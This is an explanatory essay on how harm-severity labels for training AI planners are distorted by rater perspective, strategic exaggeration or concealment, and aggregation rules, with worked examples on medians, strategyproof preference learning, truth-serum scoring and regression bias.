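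This comparison usefully separates facts from values. The degree to which anxiety damages a marriage is a matter of fact, even if people disagree about how much marriage matters. But the study was a pilot with a convenience sample, and the researchers compared only the order of six states and couldn't test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

Murphy, Boyce and colleagues (2023), in *Do misconceptions about health-related quality of life affect general population valuations*, tested whether correcting people's beliefs about health problems changes which one they consider worst. They randomly assigned 1,259 members of the UK public to three groups and asked which of three moderate problems would be the most undesirable to live with: anxiety or depression, pain or discomfort, or trouble with self-care. One group read only a description of each problem. Another also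 learned how life satisfaction differed between people with these problems, and the third learned how daily mood differed. Compared with the control group, participants were 13.4% more likely to choose anxiety or depression as the worst if they saw the life satisfaction figures, and 13.9% more likely if they saw the mood figures.

Because the assignment was random, the information must have caused the difference, but it is less clear why. People may have realised that they had misjudged depression, or they may have followed the numbers because researchers presented them. Giving another group false figures would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The true figures also came from the kind of wellbeing data that may exaggerate the weight of anxiety and depression. So the experiment shows that outside raters move their weights towards the wellbeing weights when they learn about them,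 but it does not show that the new weights are correct.

*Sick but satisfied* found that information could also make a condition seem better. Dolan and colleagues asked 645 people to choose between five years in poor health and three years in full health. When the description of extreme depression or extreme pain added that the person had "learnt to live" with it, people were about 30% less likely to choose the shorter, healthier life. The same words made no difference when people imagined being unable to walk, perhaps because they already expected to get used to it. A few words in a case description can evidently change a weight a good deal. If a developer writes that a worker "has settled in to working alone", raters will probably judge her isolation to be less harmful.

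### When people with anxiety or depression make the trade-off

*Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?* (Elliott and Tsuchiya, 2022) tested a question close to whether people with serious anxiety or depression would give up more than other people to avoid those conditions. It did not find the difference that the evidence above might suggest.

Elliott and Tsuchiya used a choice experiment in which members of the UK public repeatedly chose between two lives. A typical choice might be between five years with severe pain and moderate depression and four years with trouble walking but no pain or depression, both followed by death. Because the lives differ in length, a statistical model can express each problem as a share of a healthy year, much as a time trade-off does. Elliott and Tsuchiya compared the 59 respondents who said they were severely or extremely anxious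 or depressed with 130 others who were similar in age, sex, marital status and education. The table shows how much each problem reduced the value of a year.

| Problem in the imagined life | People with serious anxiety or depression | Matched people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe anxiety or depression | 0.098 | 0.317 |
| Extreme anxiety or depression | 0.275 | 0.474 |
| Severe pain | 0.561 | 0.218 |
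| Extreme pain | 0.640 | 0.384 |

People with serious anxiety or depression gave that problem less weight than other respondents did, though the differences were not statistically significant. They gave pain more weight, and the difference was significant at the 5% level for severe pain but only at the 10% level for extreme pain.

The people with serious anxiety or depression give extreme anxiety or depression less than half as much weight as extreme pain, while the matched group gives it somewhat more weight than extreme pain. A model trained on the first-person trade-offs would therefore weigh psychological harm less heavily against pain than one trained on the matched group's, the opposite of what one might expect.

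The evidence for that reversal is weak. With 59 people, the margins of error are around 0.3 in each direction, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in how the two groups weigh depression. Elliott and Tsuchiya urge caution because accounting for respondents' own health did not improve the model by two standard criteria. However, the heavier weight on pain also appeared in the full, unmatched sample of 767 people.

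The study interprets the difference in how depressed people weigh pain as one of values rather than knowledge, on the grounds that depression should teach people about depression but not about pain. The argument has a gap because some of the depressed people had firsthand knowledge of pain. Of the 59, 15 also had serious pain, compared with 7 of the 130 in the matched group. But people with serious pain did not weigh pain more heavily than their own matched group did, so firsthand knowledge doesn't look like a good explanation either.

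Other evidence also indicates that experience of a problem tends to lower the weight people give it in trade-offs. Elliott and Tsuchiya cite a 2017 choice experiment in which people who were at least as badly off as the imagined person gave the problem a smaller decrement on every EQ-5D dimension. In *Sick but satisfied*, people who already had some pain or depression were more willing to live longer with an extreme version of it. Dolan and colleagues suggest that these people may think the extreme version can't be much worse than what they already have, or may feel confident that they would cope.

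### Two different labels from the same person

These findings conflict only if a sufferer's trade-off and wellbeing score measure the same thing. Suppose the excluded worker rates her mood at 3 out of 10 but says she would not give up even a month of life to end her isolation. She may mean both, because the mood rating describes how her days feel, while the trade-off also includes everything she would lose by dying sooner, such as time with her daughter. As the economist Tessa Peasgood pointed out to Dolan, people who die give up everything in life, not just their health problem.

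That explains why trade-offs can be small when distress is large, but not why depressed people would weigh pain so heavily. A likelier reason is that comparing two harms requires knowledge of both, and someone with depression may have to imagine extreme pain. If so, she will tend to picture the pain filling every hour, as other outside raters do. Her answer is then a first-person report about depression combined with something close to an observer rating of pain.

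Wellbeing scores avoid this because nobody has to imagine a harm. People with depression and people in pain report how they feel, and a regression compares the two groups. But the regression will overestimate how bad depression is if people with depression use lower numbers than people in pain for the same feelings. Trade-offs avoid that problem because each person compares both harms.

Answers to questions about feelings seem to depend on who gives them. Karimi and colleagues' participants expected anxiety and depression to spoil less of life than people with those conditions reported. But in trade-off questions, sufferers do not clearly give psychological harm more weight than outsiders do. A developer who replaces crowd workers with people who have been through the harm, but still asks which of two harms they would rather avoid, may therefore see little change in the weights, or may find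 that psychological harm gets less weight.

The choice of label could easily change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose one plan leaves one worker moderately anxious or depressed for a year, and another leaves two workers in moderate pain for a year. Under the old UK value set, the first plan loses 0.152 of a healthy year (0.081 + 0.071) and the second loses 0.408, so the planner chooses the first. Under the life satisfaction weights, the losses are 0.134 and 0.042, so it chooses the second, and it would still do so if that plan left six workers in pain.

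## Exaggeration, concealment and how to collect reports that resist them

A worker who knows that the warehouse planner acts on her answers has a reason to misstate her distress. If the planner spares whoever reports the most distress, she may write 9 when she feels a 6. If her supervisor reads the forms, she may write 2. Both are strategic reports, answers that people alter because they expect them to affect what happens to them. Better questions can reduce honest memory errors, but they do little to stop a worker from deliberately giving a false answer.

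### When misreporting pays

Leaving conscience aside, a false report is worth making if

(rise in the chance of the benefit) × (value of the benefit) > (chance of getting caught) × (penalty)

Suppose exaggerating would raise the worker's chance of avoiding isolation from 30% to 60%, and avoiding it is worth $1,000 to her. The left side is then $300, and the right side is close to zero because nobody can examine her loneliness the way a doctor examines a swollen wrist. If she gave the same answer to researchers collecting 10,000 labels for a general model, the left side would also be close to zero, and she would have little reason to exaggerate. People therefore have an incentive to misreport when the label affects their own outcome and is hard to check.

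Legal claims for psychological damage meet both conditions. As *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers* explains, the higher the estimate of the damage, the more the claimant receives. People also seem to choose symptoms that are hard to check. In *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain*, Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,003 people, and about a third admitted to having feigned symptoms at some point, most commonly headaches, neck pain and symptoms of anxiety or depression. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* cites research in which the leading motives were sick leave (36.3%), social security benefits (20.6%) and insurance claims (15%). The survey suggests that exaggeration is not confined to a few habitual liars, though it doesn't mean that a third of harm labels are false.

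### Distress that people hide

Admitting to distress may do a soldier more harm than good. For *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (2012), Fear, Seddon and colleagues gave a mental health questionnaire to UK military personnel in Iraq. They alternated between two versions, so 315 people filled in an anonymous form and 296 filled in one that asked for their contact details. According to *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces*, the odds of reporting probable or near-threshold post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were 3.18 times as high on the anonymous form. At that odds ratio, if 3 in 100 people reported such symptoms under their own names, about 9 in 100 would report them anonymously.

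The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that people who feared the consequences had under-reported their symptoms. This seems right for most of the gap, because a soldier has little to gain by exaggerating on a form that nobody can trace to him, although anonymity may also encourage careless answers. Ordinary confidentiality may not be enough to prevent under-reporting. In Canadian military screening three to six months after deployment, 3.4% of personnel reported symptoms of PTSD. *The impact of the military mission in Afghanistan on mental health* describes the rates from this screening as almost certainly too low, because the answers were confidential but not anonymous.

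Exaggeration and concealment can occur in the same group. Some of the British medical and welfare officers interviewed for *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders* expected personnel to mask symptoms or to give misleading answers that would make healthy people look ill. The warehouse worker might exaggerate to get off the isolating job, or conceal her distress to avoid being marked as someone who can't get along with a team. If half her colleagues exaggerate and half conceal, the average label may look about right even though nearly every individual label is wrong.

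### Observers with something to gain

Insurers and employers often don't trust a patient's own doctor to be impartial, so they pay for an independent medical evaluation by a clinician who doesn't treat the patient. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* (Darzi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Norwegian trial that randomly assigned 5,888 people to an independent assessment or usual care. The independent evaluators recommended less sick leave than the treating doctor in 29% of cases, the same amount in 68% and more in only 3%. Random error would have produced about as many longer recommendations as shorter ones, so at least one group of doctors was biased. We can't tell which from this comparison, since treating doctors may want to keep their patients happy and evaluators may favor whoever hired them.

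Independent evaluators also disagree among themselves. Darzi and colleagues cite a review that found a median reliability of 0.45 when experts judged whether the same patients could work. A patient who suspects that the evaluator represents the insurer may describe her symptoms differently, so the evaluator's incentives can distort the first-person report as well.

An employer who supplies harm labels has a similar conflict of interest. If the isolating shift plan is cheaper, the warehouse owner benefits from a model that gives exclusion a low weight. A company that rates the harm done by its own chatbot benefits from low scores, because high ones could delay a release or require expensive changes. These incentives may matter more than those of individual sufferers, because one worker supplies a single label and a company may supply all of them. A company can also bias the labels without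 telling anyone to lie, for example by choosing raters who have never been excluded or instructing raters to count only lasting injuries as severe.

### How often people exaggerate

Darzi and colleagues combined 44 North American studies of independent medical evaluations in which the patient stood to gain something, with 9,794 patients. The estimated rate of exaggeration ranged from 17% to 67% between studies, and the pooled rate was 35% (95% confidence interval 31% to 39%). They rated the certainty of this evidence as low. About two-thirds of the patient groups had brain injuries, and most of the rest had chronic pain, so it is unclear how well the pooled rate applies to distress after mistreatment at work.

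The narrow confidence interval reflects the number of patients and studies, and does not include the uncertainty about what counts as exaggeration. None of the sets of criteria in these studies had been tested for reliability and validity. The most common set, used for 61% of the groups, requires, among other things, a substantial external incentive, which everyone seeking compensation already has. In one of the older studies, patients counted as exaggerating if they showed any one of four signs, including total disability at work or in another major role more than a year after a mild head injury. An honest patient whose mild injury had unusually bad effects would therefore have counted as exaggerating.

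Stricter criteria for suspect performance give lower estimates of how common it is. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample* reviews assessments of adults for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. When researchers counted anyone who failed a single test of effort, rates of suspect performance ranged from 15% to 49%. When they required failures on several independent tests, the range was 9% to 19%. In compensation cases, too, one well-known estimate is 40%, give or take 10 percentage points, while a critic has argued for closer to 15%, give or take 15.

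Some figures come from asking experts what they believe. In a survey described by Darzi and colleagues, 131 neuropsychologists estimated that about 30% of people making injury or disability claims exaggerated, with averages from 41% for mild head injuries to 2% for vascular dementia. *A case report and literature review of cognitive malingering and psychopathology* gives similar rates of 29% for personal injury and 30% for disability cases, against 8% for medical cases. The higher rates in injury and disability cases fit the idea that incentives matter, but experts who expect claimants to exaggerate may also be quicker to suspect them. Cost estimates also depend on the assumed rate, including the $20.02 billion that *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) cites for adult disability claims in the US social security system in 2011.

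Darzi and colleagues also conclude that almost half of women may exaggerate, compared with about a third of men, but their data don't support this. The estimated rate was 47% in studies where at least 40% of the patients were women and 31% in the others. Both figures include men and women, and the studies did not report the sexes separately. The nine studies with more women may also have differed in other ways. A developer who gave less weight to women's reports on this evidence would bias the labels.

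### What a validity test can show

Clinicians use symptom validity tests to look for exaggeration. One of these, the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology, asks patients about symptoms that few people with a real disorder have, and a score above 16 suggests exaggeration. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* (Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2022) reports that the inventory detects about 90% of people who feign symptoms (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags fewer than 10% of honest patients (a specificity above 90%).

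Suppose 10 of 100 workers exaggerate, and a test is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. It flags 9 of the 10 exaggerators, but also 9 of the 90 honest workers, so half of the people it flags are honest. The result depends on the base rate, which is the share of people who exaggerate in the first place:

| People who exaggerate, per 100 | People flagged | Share of flagged people who are honest | Share of cleared people who exaggerate |
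|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 35 | 38 | 17% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 10% | 10% |

The dispute over rates therefore affects how likely a flagged person is to be exaggerating. At Darzi and colleagues' pooled rate of 35%, five in six flagged people are exaggerating, but at 10% about half are. A passing score is informative at every rate in the table.

Clinicians may not use validity test results well. Niesten and colleagues gave 42 psychologists and psychiatrists a case about an asylum seeker with a criminal record and a motive to seem ill, then told them in stages that he had passed two validity tests. The experts' average suspicion score stayed near the middle of the scale. However, the score was the average of two ratings, how likely they thought feigning was and how confident they felt, so an expert who became more sure that the patient was genuine could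 have kept the same score. Their answers about what they would write in a report are clearer evidence. Averaged over the stages, 48% of the forensic experts and 25% of the others would have mentioned possible feigning. Teaching a separate group of students what a passing score means made little difference.

Clinical judgement without a test may be worse. Niesten and colleagues cite an experiment that sent six actors with simulated PTSD to a treatment facility. Once the clinicians knew that there were impostors, they identified 50% of them but also misclassified 57% of the genuine patients, so the people they called fakes were slightly less likely to be faking than the people they believed. Six actors are too few to tell whether clinicians generally do worse than chance, but the result gives no reason to let them discard labels by intuition.

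A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first's. With 10 exaggerators among 100 workers, about 8 exaggerators and 1 honest worker would fail both. But the same honest people may fail both tests because they are severely ill. *The Bay Area Verbal Learning Test (BAVLT)* describes a memory test with built-in checks for faking. A patient with a severe brain injury showed two of the signs of malingering, and the researchers expected more false alarms among badly impaired patients. If distress has a similar effect on other tests, a developer who deletes every flagged report will lose reports of many of the most serious harms.

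### Averages and medians

A developer can also limit how much any single report counts by using the median, or middle report, instead of the mean. Suppose five workers would truthfully rate the severity of the same treatment at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The mean and median are both 5. If the last worker reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.6 but the median stays at 5.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example of an evaluator who gains by understating a rating. The evaluator thinks an AI system's answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the mean from 5 to 4, closer to the evaluator's true rating. The median would be 6 either way. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the median is strategyproof here, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting,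 as long as each person only wants the result to be close to their own true rating.

Taking the median of harm reports limits the effect of exaggeration but often doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. A worker seeking compensation wants the result to be as high as possible, whatever she truly feels. Suppose five workers' honest reports would be 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the worker at 3 reports 10 instead, the median rises from 5 to 6, and reporting 1,000 would raise it no further. The median also gives little protection against someone who can submit several reports, a risk Conitzer and colleagues mention in online voting, where one person may take part under several accounts.

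The median can also hide serious harm to a minority. If eight workers rate their distress at 1 and two rate it at 9, the median is 1 and the mean is 2.6. A planner that multiplied the median by the number of workers would count 10 points of distress where the workers reported 26. Dropping the highest and lowest reports before taking the mean gives 2, which sacrifices some accuracy and some resistance to exaggeration. The two 9s could come from people who were badly hurt or from people who want a better shift, and no formula for combining the numbers is enough to determine which.

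### Participants who want to steer the model

The problem gets harder when people's answers determine a choice among plans instead of one number. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to voting rules that can produce at least three outcomes and let people rank them in any order. Under any such rule, somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting, unless the rule always follows one fixed voter. The theorem doesn't apply to the median in Conitzer and colleagues' example because they assume that people like a result less the further it is from their own rating, which rules out most orders. They add that people may manipulate less if they don't know how others will vote or which rule applies, but they compare relying on that ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security.

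*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to models trained on pairwise comparisons. It assumes that each participant cares about a weighted sum of features and wants the trained system to follow those weights. Some existing methods estimate everyone's weights and pick the behaviour with the highest total value across participants.

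In warehouse terms, their simplest example has one worker who cares only about safety and another who cares only about having company. Plan A provides 0.5 of each, while plan B provides 0.75 of safety and no company. If both workers are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the system picks A. But if the first worker reports a weight of −1 on company, as if it made her worse off, A appears to be worth 0 to her instead of 0.5. A's total then falls to 0.5, and the system picks B. She gains 0.25 and her colleague loses 0.5. A similar lie works against a method that tries to help whoever is worst off.

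A single participant can do far more damage than this. Suppose nearly everyone benefits greatly from one plan, and she slightly prefers another that happens to include green lockers. Nobody cares about the lockers, but if she claims to care about them as much as the system allows, she may get her plan at the others' expense. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that average welfare can fall almost to zero in such cases. Their example requires the others' weights to be well below the maximum, so that one extreme claim can outweigh all of them together.

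They also use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show how much welfare full protection can sacrifice. With k participants and no limits on what people may want, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare. For example, ten workers might each have a different favourite plan but share a second choice they like almost as much. A method that follows one worker gives her the favourite and the others almost nothing, although the shared second choice would have served all ten.

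Their own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, gives up some of that protection and adds an assumption. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a person's answers most probable. The method works in three steps:

1. It estimates each participant's weights from their comparisons, along with a range of plausible values around the estimate.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across participants, and repeats this for all the plausible values.
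3. It values each possible behaviour using the least favourable of these medians, then picks the behaviour with the highest value.

If the system had exact values for everyone's reported weights, nobody could gain by lying. Because it has to estimate them from comparisons, a participant may gain a little, up to an amount proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each person halves that limit, provided they cover the range of things the system might do.

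The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, for example by providing more safety without giving up company. The warehouse planner can't do this, because it has only two plans. An invented example with three workers and the same plans A and B shows how the median can fail in this case.

| | Weight on safety | Weight on company | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
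| Ana | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Ben | 10 | 20 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Cleo | 20 | 7 | 13.5 | 15 |
| Median weights | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Median weights if Ana claims 20 for safety | 20 | 7 | 13.5 | 15 |

Honest answers lead to plan A, which is worth a total of 35.5 to the three workers. Ana can get plan B instead by doubling the weight she reports for safety. Plan B is worth 0.5 more to her, but its total is only 30.

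Even when everyone is honest, the method can fall short of maximum welfare because it uses the median of people's weights instead of the mean, and because it has to estimate those weights from limited data. Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound on the loss from using the median shrinks as more people take part. That is reasonable if people's weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority feels far more strongly than everyone else. If eight of ten workers give a feature a weight of −1 and two give it 9, the median is −1 and the mean is 1. With 800 and 200 workers, neither number changes, and the system still does the opposite of what would maximise total welfare. This is a serious weakness for psychological harm, which may well be severe for a few people and mild for most.

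Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary training on pooled comparisons becomes strategyproof if participants answer without random error and the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. This only seems to contradict the claim that existing methods are manipulable, because the methods count answers differently. With pooled comparisons, each answer is a vote for one side of a question, and the trained model affects people's welfare, on average, as if it picked a participant at random for each question and followed that person's choice. Participants can't exaggerate how strongly they feel, so a false answer only makes the outcome they dislike more likely.

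However, this protection also hides how strongly people actually feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of welfare has no upper limit in the worst case, when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference for the opposite. The loss was limited on four real datasets, including kidney allocation and ratings of chatbot answers, because people's preferences did not have that structure, but those of the excluded worker and her ten mildly inconvenienced colleagues might. Pooling is also not always safe outside these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites research on training that works like a Borda count, where an option scores points for each rival it beats and raters who understand the rule may gain by misreporting.

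### Paying for honest answers

Another approach is to pay people so that they can expect to earn the most by answering honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods that do this for subjective answers nobody can check. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

Suppose researchers ask many excluded workers whether they suffered severe distress. Each worker answers yes or no and also predicts what share of the others will say yes. The researchers then score each answer:

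score = ln(share of people who gave the answer / average predicted share)

An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 40% say yes and the geometric average of the predictions was 25% for yes and 75% for no, a yes scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and a no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so people have a reason to predict honestly too.

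It works because people can treat their own experience as evidence about others. Say everyone believes that severe distress affects either 60% or 20% of excluded workers, with equal probability. A worker who suffered it will think the higher figure more likely, at 75%, and will expect 50% of the others to say yes. A worker who did not suffer it will expect only 33%. The sufferer therefore thinks that other people underestimate how common her answer is, and that a yes will score well. If everyone else is honest, the expected scores are:

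| | Answers yes | Answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Worker with severe distress | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Worker without it | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Each does better by telling the truth, even though nobody checks what either of them felt.

In peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, researchers use one worker's answer to predict another's, and pay the first worker according to how accurate the prediction is. In this example, a yes would lead them to predict a 50% chance that the second worker says yes, and a no would lead them to predict 33%. A sufferer believes that 50% is right, so she expects to earn more by saying yes. The researchers have to know how experiences are related across people before they can set the payments, whereas with the truth serum they get that information from the workers' predictions. A simpler scheme that pays two people whenever they agree would encourage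 both to give whatever answer they expect to be popular.

These methods have serious trouble with private suffering. They assume people start with similar beliefs and update them similarly, but an ashamed worker may think hardly anyone else feels as she does. If she expects 10% of respondents to say yes and thinks others predict 25%, she expects a yes to score −0.92 and a no to score 0.18, so the truth serum would reward her for hiding her distress. The problem is worse for unusual harms, because there may be no group with comparable experiences to supply the predictions.

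The payments also have to outweigh what people gain by lying. In the table, honesty improves the sufferer's score by 0.30, which is worth about $3 at $10 a point. The warehouse worker could gain $300 by exaggerating to the planner. Workers who know one another could also agree to say yes. Even perfect honesty would not correct for differences in how people use a rating scale.

### Simpler protections

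Removing the incentive to exaggerate or conceal is often easier than offering a stronger incentive to be honest. Researchers could collect labels from people who have already left a workplace, tell them that their answers won't affect any claim or shift, and keep their names from employers. The results from British troops in Iraq suggest that anonymity can greatly affect how much people conceal. But researchers can't link anonymous answers to later records, which is why the main British military studies are confidential instead. An outside body could hold the key that links names to answers, if workers trust it.

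Separation works less well for the planner, which needs information about how the people in this warehouse feel. The general severity weights could come from separate research, and current workers could report only facts about their situation, such as how many shifts they work alone. Managers can check those facts more easily than feelings. But this loses some of the information that made first-person reports valuable, particularly about people who suffer much more than others from the same treatment.

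Requiring a little time or effort to make a report can discourage casual exaggeration. A worker who must complete a 40-minute interview before she can request a different shift probably won't do so over a minor annoyance. But this improves the labels only if the requirement deters people who exaggerate more than people who are suffering. Someone with depression may find a long form exhausting, and someone who has been humiliated may not want to describe it to a stranger, so the people with the most serious harm could be the first to give up.

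Random audits avoid burdening everyone by checking only some reports, chosen by chance, against interviews, daily mood records or accounts from people the worker trusts. When audits miss many lies, penalties must be harsh to deter lying. If a lie is worth $300, and the auditor checks 5% of reports and detects half of the lies in them, the penalty has to exceed $12,000. If the audit also wrongly penalizes 10% of the honest people it checks, every honest worker who reports faces an expected loss of $60 at that penalty, and many would stay silent.

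Audits are more useful for estimating how common exaggeration is. With a test that is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, the estimate is

share who exaggerate = (share flagged − 0.10) / 0.80

so if the test flags 18% of a random sample, about 10% are exaggerating. The developer can then allow for exaggeration in the group as a whole without accusing anybody. This depends on the two accuracy figures being right for these workers, which is doubtful if most of the evidence comes from people whom researchers instructed to fake symptoms.

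Developers who rely on feedback from unvetted users can also include questions with a known answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two language models, one known to be better, and giving less weight to users who don't prefer the better model. A harm survey could similarly ask whether one month of exclusion is worse than six. This would catch people who click at random, but a worker who wants a better shift can answer that question correctly and still exaggerate her distress.

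## How errors in labels become errors in learned weights

Harm labels contain errors even when they are collected carefully. Some small errors are enough to reverse the warehouse planner's choices, even though some large ones have no effect on the weights a model learns. An invented example shows why.

Suppose every harm has a physical part P and an emotional part E, each between 0 and 10, and a point of one is exactly as bad as a point of the other:

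true severity = P + E

Nobody knows the true severity of a real harm, but in an invented case we can set the severity, add a known error to the labels, and work out what the model learns.

### Observers who miss part of the harm

Observers in this example see all of the physical injury but only 40% of the emotional injury, so their labels are

observer rating = P + 0.4E

A developer collects thousands of these ratings and fits a weighted sum of P and E to them by least squares, the standard method, which minimises the squared differences between predictions and labels. The fitted weights are 1 on P and 0.4 on E. They reproduce the observers' ratings exactly, so a developer who tested the model on new observer ratings would think it was perfect.

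The planner then chooses between action A, with P = 4 and E = 0, and action B, with P = 0 and E = 7. The true severities are 4 and 7, so it should choose A. The model scores them at 4 and 2.8, so the planner chooses B.

B's score is 7 times the visibility of emotional harm, so the planner's choice changes at a visibility of 4/7, or about 0.57. Observers who saw 60% of the emotional injury would rate B at 4.2 instead of 7, but the planner would still choose correctly. At 40%, it would impose an emotional harm to avoid a smaller physical one whenever the emotional harm was less than 2.5 times as bad. Across many choices between a purely physical harm and a purely emotional one, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, a planner trained at 40% visibility would choose wrongly 30% of the time.

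If observers underrated both kinds of harm equally, the order would survive. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, showed that an instrument that multiplies every measurement by a constant also multiplies the estimated effect of a treatment by that constant. Observers who saw 40% of both kinds of injury would likewise produce two weights of 0.4. A and B would score 1.6 and 2.8, and the planner would choose A. (A planner that weighed harm against money would still treat all harm as too cheap.)

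### Sufferers with something to gain

Now let the labels come from the people harmed. They report their injuries accurately unless they stand to gain from a high rating, in which case they add 2 points. People with worse emotional injuries are more likely to be seeking compensation or a transfer, so suppose that the chance of having something to gain is 10% at E = 1, 20% at E = 2 and so on. The average report is

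P + E + 2 × 0.1E = P + 1.2E

and least squares gives E a weight of 1.2. The table adds two more actions, C and D, to show where this goes wrong.

| Action | P | E | True severity | Score from observers' labels | Score from self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 7 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 6.6 |

When trained on self-reports, the planner chooses correctly between A and B but picks C over D, although C is slightly worse. When trained on observers' labels, it correctly picks D over C, but only because it would pick D even if D's emotional injury were 10. On the same random pairs as before, the planner trained on self-reports would be wrong about 8% of the time. Its weight on E would have to reach 2.5 before it was wrong as often as the planner trained on observers' labels. These rates follow from the invented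 figures, so they are not evidence that self-reports are better in practice.

The extra 0.2 arises because the model has no feature for the incentive, so the weight on E includes some of the points that the incentive added. The error equals the missing feature's effect multiplied by how fast that feature rises with E, or 2 × 0.1. If everyone had the same 50% chance of gaining, the average label would rise by 1 and the weight on E would stay at 1. If people subtracted 2 points because they feared for their jobs, and the chance of that rose with E in the same way, the weight would fall to 0.8.

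A developer can correct for this by recording whether each reporter had a claim pending. The regression then gives the claim a weight of 2 and E its proper weight of 1, and the planner can score every case as if nobody had a claim. The correction is riskier with real data, where people may make claims because they were hurt in ways that the case description leaves out. Subtracting the effect of having a claim would then subtract some real suffering too.

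### Which errors change the weights

A label is the true severity plus an error, so the learned weights are the true weights plus the weights from regressing the errors on the same features. The observers' error is −0.6E, which lowers the weight on E from 1 to 0.4. The average error in the self-reports is 0.2E, which raises the weight from 1 to 1.2. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proves more formally that a regression trained on a stand-in for the true outcome makes systematically distorted predictions when the stand-in's error is correlated with the features.

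Label errors that are unrelated to the features don't bias the learned weights, however large the errors are, but they do make the weights less certain. Nab and colleagues simulated 50,000 small trials of an iron supplement that raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. When they increased the spread of the measurements by 75%, the average estimate stayed at about 6.9, but the share of trials that missed the effect rose from about 20% to 38%. The usual remedy is to divide the planned sample size by the reliability of the labels, so if ratings of exclusion have a reliability of 0.5, the developer needs twice as many ratings.

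A much smaller error can distort an estimate more if it affects only one group. In the same simulations, an instrument that read 5% too high for everyone raised the estimated effect from 6.9 to 7.2. When it read 5% too high only for women who took the supplement, the estimate nearly doubled to 13.3, because 5% of a typical haemoglobin level is almost as large as the effect. A developer who asks clinicians to rate injuries and crowd workers to rate exclusion runs the same risk, since even a slight difference in how the two groups use the scale would affect the learned weights.

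When labels are biased, adding features to a model can make it worse at predicting the outcome of interest. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) examined scores that estimate whether someone will commit another crime. The labels record arrests, and police make more arrests for the same conduct in some neighbourhoods than in others. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but can worsen its predictions of crime.

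Something similar could happen with workplace complaints. Suppose some warehouses have an active complaints office, which records more complaints for the same amount of mistreatment and also makes observers take each case more seriously. Among workers with the same number of recorded complaints, those at a warehouse with such an office have probably suffered less, but a model that includes the office as a feature will predict more harm for them.

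Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that, in a linear model, a developer should drop a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the truth in the other. When the labels contain only independent noise, extra features generally help. The rule for dropping features is hard to apply because developers can measure a feature's correlation with the labels but usually have to guess its correlation with the truth.

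### Random answers in comparisons

When raters compare cases instead of scoring them, random error does bias the result. If 88% of raters call one case worse than another, the Bradley–Terry gap between the two scores is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0. Now suppose that raters answer 30% of the questions by tossing a coin. The share becomes

0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.766

and the gap is ln(0.766/0.234), or about 1.2. None of the raters is biased towards either case, and hiring more of them would only make the developer more confident in the wrong gap. Errors in a numerical rating can cancel because the rating can be too high or too low. When nearly everyone would answer a comparison the same way, a coin toss mostly adds votes for the other side.

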